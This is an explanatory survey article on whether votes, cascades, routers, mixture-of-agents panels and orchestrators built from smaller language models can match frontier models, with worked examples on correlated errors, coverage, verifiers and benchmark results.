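# Whether ensembles, cascades and routers of smaller models can match frontier models

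## What it means for a combination of models to match a frontier model

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ widely in ability and price. The frontier models at a given date are the most capable single models available then. A composite system tries to produce similar work by calling two or more models, or one model several times, and returning one answer. The models it may call are its pool. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "compound AI system" for anything that handles a task with several interacting components, which can include search engines and code interpreters. Composite systems are compound AI systems that combine models with models.

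To a user, a combination of models can look exactly like a single model. *Micro-Agent* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source program for running models, describes software that takes a request under one model name, consults several models and returns one ordinary response. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 among the commercial products that already choose between models in real time.

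### One question sent five ways

Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice and adds that the tenant owes rent until the end of the month in which the notice runs out. If the tenant gives notice on 14 March, the notice runs out on 13 May and the rent stops on 31 May. A model asked when the rent stops will answer 13 May if it overlooks the second clause.

In a vote, the question goes to several models, or several times to one model with some randomness in its output, and the system returns the most common answer unchanged. If the answers are 31 May, 13 May and 31 May, it returns 31 May. If two of the three models had missed the month-end clause, it would have returned 13 May. Voting is therefore vulnerable to error correlation, the tendency of different models to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. Votes can also be weighted. vLLM offers a version that weights each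 model by a rating, and *RE-PRESENT* (2026) uses log-linear pooling, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give each option. Under that rule, one model that is nearly certain an option is wrong can prevent it from being chosen.

A panel starts the same way, with several models drafting answers, but then another model, the synthesizer, reads the drafts and writes a new answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave this method its usual name, mixture-of-agents. Its prompt tells the synthesizer that some drafts may be biased or incorrect and that it should not simply copy them. The process can run in layers, with each layer's drafts going to the models in the next, and the same model may be used in several positions. In OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a commercial product, a judge model sorts the panel's responses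 into points of consensus, contradictions and blind spots before the final answer is written. The final answer may match none of the drafts. For example, if one model finds the month-end clause but miscounts the days and answers 30 June, while another counts correctly to 13 May but misses the clause, a good synthesizer can combine the correct parts to reach the right answer, 31 May. A bad synthesizer can also give a wrong answer when one of the drafts was right.

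A cascade orders models from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest answers first, and a reliability check decides whether that answer goes to the user or the question goes to the next model. The check might use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or a second pass in which the model verifies its answer; vLLM lists both. In the lease example, the stronger model gets the question only if the cheap model's "13 May" appears unreliable, so if the cheap model is highly confident, its answer goes straight to the user.

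A router picks one model before any model has answered, based on the question and perhaps on prices and past scores, and passes that model's answer on unchanged. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routers, which make a single decision from the query, from cascades, which decide after looking at a response. A router therefore cannot detect a bad answer. Given a question about a lease, for example, it can only guess which model tends to handle such questions well.

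An orchestrator is a model trained to divide a task, assign the parts to other models and combine the results. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes one, Fugu-Ultra, that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask in plain language, the number of the worker model that should do it, and an access list of the earlier results that the worker may read. For the lease, the plan might ask one worker to list every clause that affects the end date, a second to count sixty days from 14 March, and a third, with access to both results, to state the date. The output of the last step is the answer. Plain Fugu, the faster product in the same family, scores the workers and sends the input to one of them without writing subtasks. It is therefore a router on a single question, although in a long exchange it can choose again at every turn.

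Real systems mix these methods, as Moslem and Kelleher point out. The vLLM software first classifies each request, then picks a cascade, a panel or another method. Some systems combine models while they are still generating text. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "ensemble during inference". The system merges segments of text from several models, appends the result to the text so far, and feeds it all back to the models.

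### Mixture-of-experts is the inside of one model

Mixture-of-agents is different from mixture-of-experts, although Wang and colleagues say they took inspiration from it. A mixture-of-experts model is a single model in which some layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and a gate that chooses among them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described such a layer with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which run for any one example. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form today. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the gate multiplies the model's internal representation by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the few highest scores and turns them into weights that sum to one. The layer then outputs the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

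DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, built its V4-Pro model this way. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and about 49 billion of them are active at a time. None of its experts could answer the lease question alone. They are trained together, exchange numbers inside the network, and are released as one set of weights under one name. In a composite system, the members instead exchange text, and each can answer a question by itself. They may come from competing companies, and an operator can replace one without changing the others.

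A mixture-of-experts model counts as one model and can be part of a pool like any other. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026), for example, tests a pool of fourteen models that includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model built by combining others before release also counts as one. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them, and users call only that model.

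### What is in the pool

"Smaller models match the frontier" can mean three quite different things, depending on which models the system may call.

A small-model pool consists of open models of about 7 billion parameters each. *The Avengers* (2025) combined ten, and Li and colleagues assembled twenty for one half of their benchmark. Matching a frontier model would be most surprising with this kind of pool, because anyone who can download and run ten small models would then have an ability that otherwise takes an enormous training run.

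A second-tier pool consists of cheaper models just below the frontier. In August 2026, according to the price list in Lee's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, while the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. The open models that Wang and colleagues combined in 2024, including a 110-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, were second-tier at the time. A claim that such a pool matches a frontier model is mostly a claim about price and access. A match does not show that large training runs are unnecessary, because the models in the pool were themselves produced by large training runs, often at the same companies that make the frontier models.

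A frontier pool consists of rival frontier models. Fugu-Ultra's includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Matching the frontier with such a pool means almost nothing, because a system can match GPT-5.5 by forwarding every question to it. To show anything more, the system must outperform its own members or match a model stronger than all of them. Sakana AI makes the second comparison, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not in the pool because they were not publicly accessible. Even a clear success would not be evidence about small models, because frontier models did the work. The orchestrator is weaker than the models it directs, so such a result is easily misreported as a modest model reaching the frontier.

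Many pools are mixed. The other half of Li and colleagues' benchmark has thirteen models of very different cost, with GPT-5 at the top. It makes sense to classify a mixed pool by its strongest member, because a cascade that ends in a frontier model still needs that model.

Whether smaller models can together match a frontier model also matters for model-level rules, which apply to a single model because of a property, such as the computing power used to train it, or because an order names it. These rules restrain less than their text suggests if models they don't cover can jointly do the work of a model they do cover.

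### Best single model, oracle and coverage

Three reference points appear in nearly every study of composite systems. In a made-up example that illustrates them, models A, B and C each answer the same ten questions once.

| Question | A | B | C | At least one right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | right | right | yes |
| 3 | right | right | right | yes |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | yes |
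| 5 | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | yes |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Total right | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The best single model is the one in the pool with the highest average score, which here is A with seven. If a composite of A, B and C scores seven or less, it is not worth building for accuracy, because calling A every time does at least as well.

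The oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer if any model in the pool gave one. It would have to know the answers in advance, so it can't be built, but its score of nine is the upper limit for any method that chooses among the models' answers. A perfect router would also score nine, by sending questions 8 and 9 to B and the rest to A. Two or more models are right on only six questions, so if the wrong models always agree on the same wrong answer, voting scores six, which is below A alone. If the wrong models always disagree with one another and ties go to A, voting scores eight. The models' individual scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how correlated their errors are.

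Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the sampled answers is correct: 90 percent in the table. With one answer per model, that is simply the oracle's score as a percentage. The term is more useful when one model answers many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, separate coverage from what they call precision, the ability to pick the correct sample out of the pile. Where a program can check answers, as unit tests do for code, precision largely takes care of itself. For the lease question it does not. To estimate coverage they draw N samples per question, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the N would include a correct one:

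1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten samples, three of them correct, two tries would succeed with probability 1 − 21/45, or about 53 percent. Averaging over all questions gives the coverage at k tries.

Coverage never falls as samples accumulate, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that it levels off at the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. The paper also shows that estimating coverage from the average success rate overstates the gains from more sampling. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, two tries at each cover 75 percent of them on average. If it instead always solves one and never solves the other, its average success rate is still one half, but coverage stays at 50 percent however many times it tries.

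The best single model can change with the method of evaluation. In Lee's data, five different models ranked first, depending on the scoring rule and the language of the questions. The oracle's score includes lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three models guessing blindly and independently will include a right answer 58 percent of the time, so no real system could fully close the gap to the oracle on such tests. The oracle is also an upper limit only for methods that choose among the models' answers. A synthesizer that combines two half-right drafts into the correct answer, 31 May, has beaten it, and an orchestrator can do the same by splitting the work differently.

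### Four standards of matching

The least demanding standard is to beat the best single model in the pool. Li and colleagues measure this by dividing the system's accuracy on each dataset by the best single model's, subtracting one, and averaging over the datasets. In the table, where the best single model got seven of ten questions right, a composite that got eight would show a gain of 14 percent (8/7 − 1). Most people would call that ten percentage points, so it helps to check which figure an announcement uses. A lead of one question in ten is also thin. When Lee reran the same models on the same questions with identical settings, about one result in twenty flipped between right and wrong.

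When most people hear that small models match the frontier, they take it to mean that the combination equals a stronger model outside the pool. Suppose a model D, outside the pool, gets nine of the ten questions right. The composite that scored eight has beaten its own best member but still falls short of D. The meaning of a match also depends on when the comparison was made. Wang and colleagues compared their system with GPT-4 Omni in 2024, and equalling that model then does not show that a combination can equal the frontier models of late 2026.

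Doing either of these at equal or lower cost is a separate requirement, because using a vote or a panel means paying for several answers to get one.

A single frontier model handles contracts, code, arithmetic and conversation, so a composite that equals it on one benchmark has matched only part of what it does. Composite systems are also unusually easy to fit to a test, because the builder can adjust the pool of models, the thresholds, the prompts and the synthesizer until the score goes up. Lee discloses that the study chose the best model for each type of task and scored that choice on the same 294 questions. Testing on fresh questions of the same kind would guard against this overfitting, and testing on different kinds of task would be more demanding. The hardest test would be long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or days. These tasks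 have no single short answer for the system to vote on, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

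## Voting and repeated sampling

A voting system extracts the final answer from each reply, treats equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and then counts the votes. Researchers call the method self-consistency when the votes come from repeated samples of one model rather than from different models. Some systems vote at every step of a long task instead of once at the end, but the calculation for each vote is the same.

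### When a majority beats its members

Suppose three voters each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be the voter who errs. The vote succeeds in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4 percent. For an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the accuracy is the sum of

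C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k from n. With three voters this comes to 3p² − 2p³. Nine voters at 70 percent reach 90.1 percent, and the figure approaches 100 percent as more join. Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785.

If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the same formula gives 35.2 percent for three voters and 26.7 percent for nine. Voting therefore helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones, and most tests contain both. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed the combined effect with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions, where accuracy rose with the first few extra calls and then fell. For example, on a hypothetical test with 90 percent easy questions, which the model gets right 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent hard ones,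 which it gets right 40 percent of the time, one call scores 85 percent and a vote of seven scores 92.7 percent. With more votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so the overall score drops back toward 90 percent.

The 50 percent threshold applies only when there are two possible answers. With more, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right number 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong numbers 10 percent of the time, the right number will win a large vote almost every time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that its own majority formula is pessimistic for open-ended questions because it does not account for votes splitting among different wrong answers.

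On a multiple-choice test, wrong answers are spread over only a few options, so a wrong answer can more easily win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few questions improved a lot. The average matters most to someone running thousands of questions, so the title somewhat overstates the harm. Both models also scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

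Newer models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether voting still works on them by comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. This should make voting less effective, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right, from 37 percent to 14 on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, voting raised their accuracy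 by only about one percentage point, compared with 3.5 for the non-reasoning models.

### Weighted votes

When some voters are more accurate than others, their votes can be given more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, for two options and independent errors, the best weight for a voter with accuracy x is proportional to ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. When all voters are equally accurate, as in the usual case of repeated samples from one model, the weights are equal and a plain majority is optimal.

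Two small calculations show how much the weights can matter. With voters that are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, an unweighted vote is right 79.2 percent of the time. The optimal weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the two weak voters cannot outvote the strong one, and the weighted vote scores 90 percent. With voters at 80, 70 and 70 percent, the optimal weights are about 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The two weaker voters win if they agree, and the vote scores 82.6 percent. A vote among unequal models therefore helps only if the weaker ones are close enough to the best one that they are usually right when they jointly disagree with it.

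Weighting by confidence on each question has been less successful. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight open models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain one 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56 percent of the time. Agreement among samples can also mislead. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples and found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA question in more than 80 percent of its samples, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The figure is rough because students on a graduate course collected the samples without logging exact model versions, but it is far too high for a reliable confidence score.

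### How often models make the same mistake

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the three voters at 70 percent all give the same answer on 60 percent of questions and are independent on the rest. Accuracy is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 78.4, or about 73.4 percent, so most of the gain from voting is lost. Adding more voters can raise accuracy to at most 82 percent, because even with unlimited voters, only the independent questions would all be answered correctly, while accuracy on the others would stay at 70 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit from a smoother model, in which each voter's error depends partly on a factor they all share. If that factor accounts for half the variation, voting among models that are each 70 percent accurate can't exceed about 77 percent accuracy.

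Real models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to compare pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies, which makes it less likely that pools will become more independent as their models improve.

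*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, while a vote among all fifteen scored 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns correlation into a count of independent votes. If k voters have an average pairwise error correlation of r, they are worth

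k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority scored 72.0 percent. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94, and the best single model got 71.8. Cleverer weighting closed at most 11 percent of that gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of the items. One reason for caution is that the right answer here was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were split. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

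A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by pairing models with different prompts, to check labels for online shopping products. By the same formula, the panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat every individual judge.

The mix of abilities in the pool matters at least as much as its size. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested all 455 possible three-model votes among fifteen models, ranging from the frontier model Claude Opus 4.8 to cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano. The average trio scored 10 percentage points below its own best member on a hard multiple-choice test and 2 points below on an easier mix. When Chen instead used six models of similar accuracy, one answer from each of three models beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2 points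 and not statistically significant. Voting across models seems to help when they are similarly accurate, but the gain is small.

Picking models from different families helps less than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 open models and reading their verdicts from their internal activity. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). Pairing across families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With p at 20 percent, by this formula, that cut lowers shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, because p² contributes 4 percentage points whatever the correlation. The measured drop was smaller, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a different way of reading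 the verdicts, shared errors rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model usually helps more than choosing one from a different family.

Choosing more diverse models can improve voting somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Poor joint compression suggests that the models build their text differently. Among 38 models, groups of five picked for high diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Correct majority answers rose by less, from 71.6 to 72.4, because some of the avoided errors became questions with no majority.

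Pairwise correlation is also an incomplete guide. Josef Chen proves that it cannot determine how often every model fails at once, and an example with three models and four questions shows why. In one pool, all three models miss question 1, and each misses a different one of the other three. In another pool, no model misses question 1, and each pair of models misses a different one of the other three. In both pools, every model gets two questions wrong, and any two models fail together on exactly one. Yet voting answers three questions correctly in the first pool. In the second, it answers only one correctly if models that fail together give the same wrong answer, although the oracle score is four out of four.

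### Why a right answer can lose

Repeated sampling can also fail because the system doesn't select a right answer that the model has generated. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on competition mathematics. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the methods they used to pick an answer, including majority voting, improved at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

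*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference between coverage and final accuracy the generation-verification gap. Extra samples tend to widen it because they add coverage through right answers that appear only once or twice, which a vote usually discards. On hard geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a gap of 22 percentage points with eight samples and 31 points with sixteen. With sixteen samples, coverage was 69 percent and a weighted vote scored 38 percent. When only one of the sixteen was right, the vote picked it 5 percent of the time.

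Instead of counting votes, best-of-n selection scores each of n sampled answers and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer, or verifier, can be a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), a general model acting as a judge, or an ordinary program. In that geometry study, when only one sample was right, best-of-n picked it 15 percent of the time, three times as often as the vote did. When at least three samples were right, the vote did 8 points better. With a perfect verifier and independent samples, if the model is right with probability p on each sample, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5 percent, fifty samples give a 92 percent chance of success. A vote over the same fifty would usually fail if one wrong answer came up more than 5 percent of the time.

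Adding good scores to a vote does not fully remove this weakness. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a score-weighted vote can keep failing no matter how many samples it gets, even if every score is exact, because enough copies of a mediocre answer outweigh a few copies of the best one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an even simpler case, a task in which the model proposes every option equally often although one of them is faulty. Counting proposals then gives no information about which option to avoid, so that information has to come from another source.

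In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote over 16 responses. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16 responses, so better selection could not have helped. Asking the same model to reason further rarely changed the answer. Running programs to check the result fixed more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement tested. Josef Chen's data show that selection is limited even with a large pool of models, since all 67 models, from frontier to small, missed the same 5 percent of problems on MATH-500. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, while an oracle that always picked a correct answer when any model had one scored 94.8 percent.

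Lucky guesses can inflate an oracle score a good deal. Chen took 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions that at least one model had always answered correctly and asked them again without the options. On ten of them, every model then failed. The 98.4 percent in the Colombian law study is probably somewhat inflated too.

### Tests, proof checkers and imperfect verifiers

A proof checker or a test suite solves the selection problem because it checks each answer on its own, so it can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in hundreds of attempts. Brown and colleagues showed the effect on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public code repositories. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43 percent. This is one of the clearest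 cases of a weaker model outperforming the frontier models of its day, but it had a large advantage because the tests used to choose among its attempts were the same ones used to grade the benchmark. A programmer facing a new bug rarely has those tests.

Proof checkers come closest to the ideal. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows. It therefore essentially never accepts a wrong proof of the stated theorem, though someone still has to state the right theorem. Unit tests are weaker, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input.

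That weakness is the subject of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, which first appeared as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, a system that resamples until something passes will sometimes stop at a wrong one. Let the verifier accept right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

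t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

and n does not appear in it. Suppose the tests pass every right program and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model writes a right program 30 percent of the time, about 90 percent of accepted programs are right. If it does so 1 percent of the time, only 17 percent are. Resampling therefore works worst where a weak model most needs it, on problems it almost never solves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out the transition: with few samples the system performs almost as if its verifier made no false acceptances, and with many it hits a ceiling that more samples cannot lift.

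When there are no tests, a model can write them. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) evaluated this approach with up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model. CodeT, an established rule for choosing programs by their results on model-written tests, scored 26.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The best possible choice using the same test results would have scored 34.0 percent, so CodeT left some of the available information unused. On BigCodeBench, which has more practical programming tasks, right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the generated tests, so no rule based on those tests could have separated them.

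### SLM-MUX

*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for voting with small models. Each model answers the question several times, and its most common answer is scored by the share of samples that gave it. The system returns the answer with the highest score. If two models tie, it uses the answer from the one that was more accurate on validation questions.

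This differs from pooling all the samples in one vote. Suppose three models each answer the lease question three times. One gives 31 May every time, and the other two each give 13 May twice and 30 June once. A pooled vote returns 13 May by four to three, while SLM-MUX returns 31 May. The models never read each other's answers, because discussion tended to lead small models into mistakes in the paper's experiments. SLM-MUX chooses a model after the models have answered, whereas *The Avengers* chooses beforehand, based on the type of question.

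The researchers chose which models to combine by testing every combination from a pool of five on 500 validation questions. They scored each combination by the share of questions that at least one member got right, minus the share on which one member was consistently wrong while another was right. They then compared the best pairs with Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger open model from 2024, on GPQA, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

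| Benchmark | Pair | Better member alone | Pair combined | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5% | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B | 45.1% | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| GSM8K | Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 93.7% | 90.4% |

As the paper says, two small models together beat Qwen 2.5 72B on GPQA and GSM8K and equalled it on MATH. The gains over the better member of each pair are larger than most in this literature, but the comparison with the 72B model is weaker evidence than it looks. The best pair on GPQA was different from the best pair on the other two benchmarks, and the stronger model in the GPQA pair already matched the 72B model alone. Each combined score is the best from a range of two to nine samples per model, while the table includes no voting result for the 72B model. Some of the "small" models also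 have 24 or 27 billion parameters, several times the size of those in a typical small-model pool. A pair of more typical size, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached 79.5 percent on MATH, nearly three points below the 72B model.

The paper acknowledges that its selection rule can fail when a model is consistently wrong. Its mathematical argument assumes that wrong answers scatter, but measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Althoubi suggest that often they don't. Even under that assumption, the argument provides only a loose guarantee. For two models whose accuracies differ by 20 points, it guarantees nothing at nine samples, and about 150 are needed to guarantee a 90 percent chance of picking the better one. The method does much better than this in practice, but adding models can still reduce accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy peaked at 51.8 percent with three models and fell to 45.2 with five,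 below the 48.0 of the best single model in that test. Much of the method's advantage over a pooled vote also disappears with more sampling. On MATH, the lead was 4.5 points at two samples per model, but only 0.3 when each method used its best number of samples.

When the same rule combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 60.1 percent on GPQA, nine points above the better of the two. It gained less than one point on MATH-500 because the two models mostly solved the same problems.

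Qwen 2.5 72B was not a frontier model in 2026, and the paper's figures show it already trailed stronger models at the time of the tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone scored 90.4 percent on MATH and 63.6 percent on GPQA, far above the best pairs of small models. In Josef Chen's measurements from June 2026, the best single model scored 84.6 percent on a set of 130 GPQA questions.

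## Panels whose drafts are merged into one answer

Voting doesn't work for tasks like writing a market analysis or a letter to a landlord, because no two models write the same text. A mixture-of-agents can instead merge the drafts from different models. A simpler system merges several drafts from a single model, and much of the research on panels is a debate over which of the two works better.

### Mixture-of-agents, layer by layer

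Wang and colleagues arrange the models in layers. Each model in the first layer, called a proposer, answers the user's prompt without seeing the others' work. A program then joins these answers to a fixed instruction and the original prompt, and sends the whole text to every model in the second layer. If x(i) is the text that layer i receives and A(i, j) is the answer that its jth model writes, the next layer receives

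x(i + 1) = instruction + A(i, 1) + … + A(i, n) + x(1)

where + means joining texts end to end. The last layer has only one model, the synthesizer (the paper calls it the aggregator), and the user sees its answer. With six models and three layers, one question takes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls, and the first twelve must finish before the user sees a word.

The 2024 pool had six second-tier open models. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4 grader compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4. After a correction for answer length, the three-layer panel won 65.1 percent of its comparisons. GPT-4 Omni won 57.5 percent, and WizardLM 8x22B, the best single model in the pool, won 51.3 percent. On MT-Bench, which scores short conversations out of ten, the panel got 9.25, between GPT-4 Turbo at 9.31 and GPT-4 Omni at 9.19.

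AlpacaEval is weak evidence that open models had caught up with GPT-4 Omni. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters that had a win rate of 76.7 percent on its own, higher than any of the 2024 panels. This small model is unlikely to be more capable than GPT-4 Omni. The benchmark measures which answers a GPT-4 grader picks, and developers can tune a model for that.

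The experiments also showed that drafting and merging are different skills. With the same six drafts and two layers, Qwen1.5-110B reached a win rate of 61.3 percent as synthesizer, compared with 43.9 percent alone. WizardLM was the stronger model alone but reached 52.9 percent as synthesizer, hardly better than its unaided answers.

Wang and colleagues then had Qwen1.5-110B pick the best of the six drafts instead of writing a new answer. Merged answers won clearly more often. They tended to share the most wording with the drafts that the grader scored highest, so the synthesizer works partly by favoring the better drafts. For one question about the song "Smooth", the grader gave one draft 0.99, another 0.35 and the other four zero, and the merged answer also got 0.99. For another question, none of the drafts scored well and the merged answer reached 0.33.

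### Drafts from one good model

Wang and colleagues credited part of the gain to variety. Six drafts from six models led to a score of 61.3 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for six drafts from one model. The choice of that one model matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't name it. Its table of individual proposers gives exactly 56.7 for Qwen1.5-110B and 63.8 for WizardLM. So the single model was probably Qwen, and drafts from WizardLM alone seem to have beaten the full mixture in the original data.

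Li and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B merge six drafts from WizardLM, a method they call Self-MoA. It scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for a two-layer panel of all six models.

They also tested a pool of three small specialist models: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for code and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. Each panel produced six drafts, and Qwen2-7B merged them into one answer. They tried 13 ways of dividing the six drafts among the models. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), CRUX (predicting what short programs do) and MATH.

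| Benchmark | Best single model | Best of 13 mixtures | Drafts from the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | Drafts from the best model, merged by that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. Part of the loss came from the synthesizer. When Qwen2-7B merged drafts that all came from the mathematics specialist, the result was still about a point worse than a single answer from that specialist. Self-MoA also gained only 0.2 points on MATH while using several times as much computation.

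The comparison favours Self-MoA in one respect, because it assumes that someone knows which model is best for each benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore averaged scores across the three benchmarks as if no one knew which benchmark a question came from. Merging drafts from DeepSeek-Coder alone, the best model on average, then scored 59.7 percent, and the best mixture of models scored 60.0 percent. Using the right model for each question, with the same synthesizer, scored 62.7 percent.

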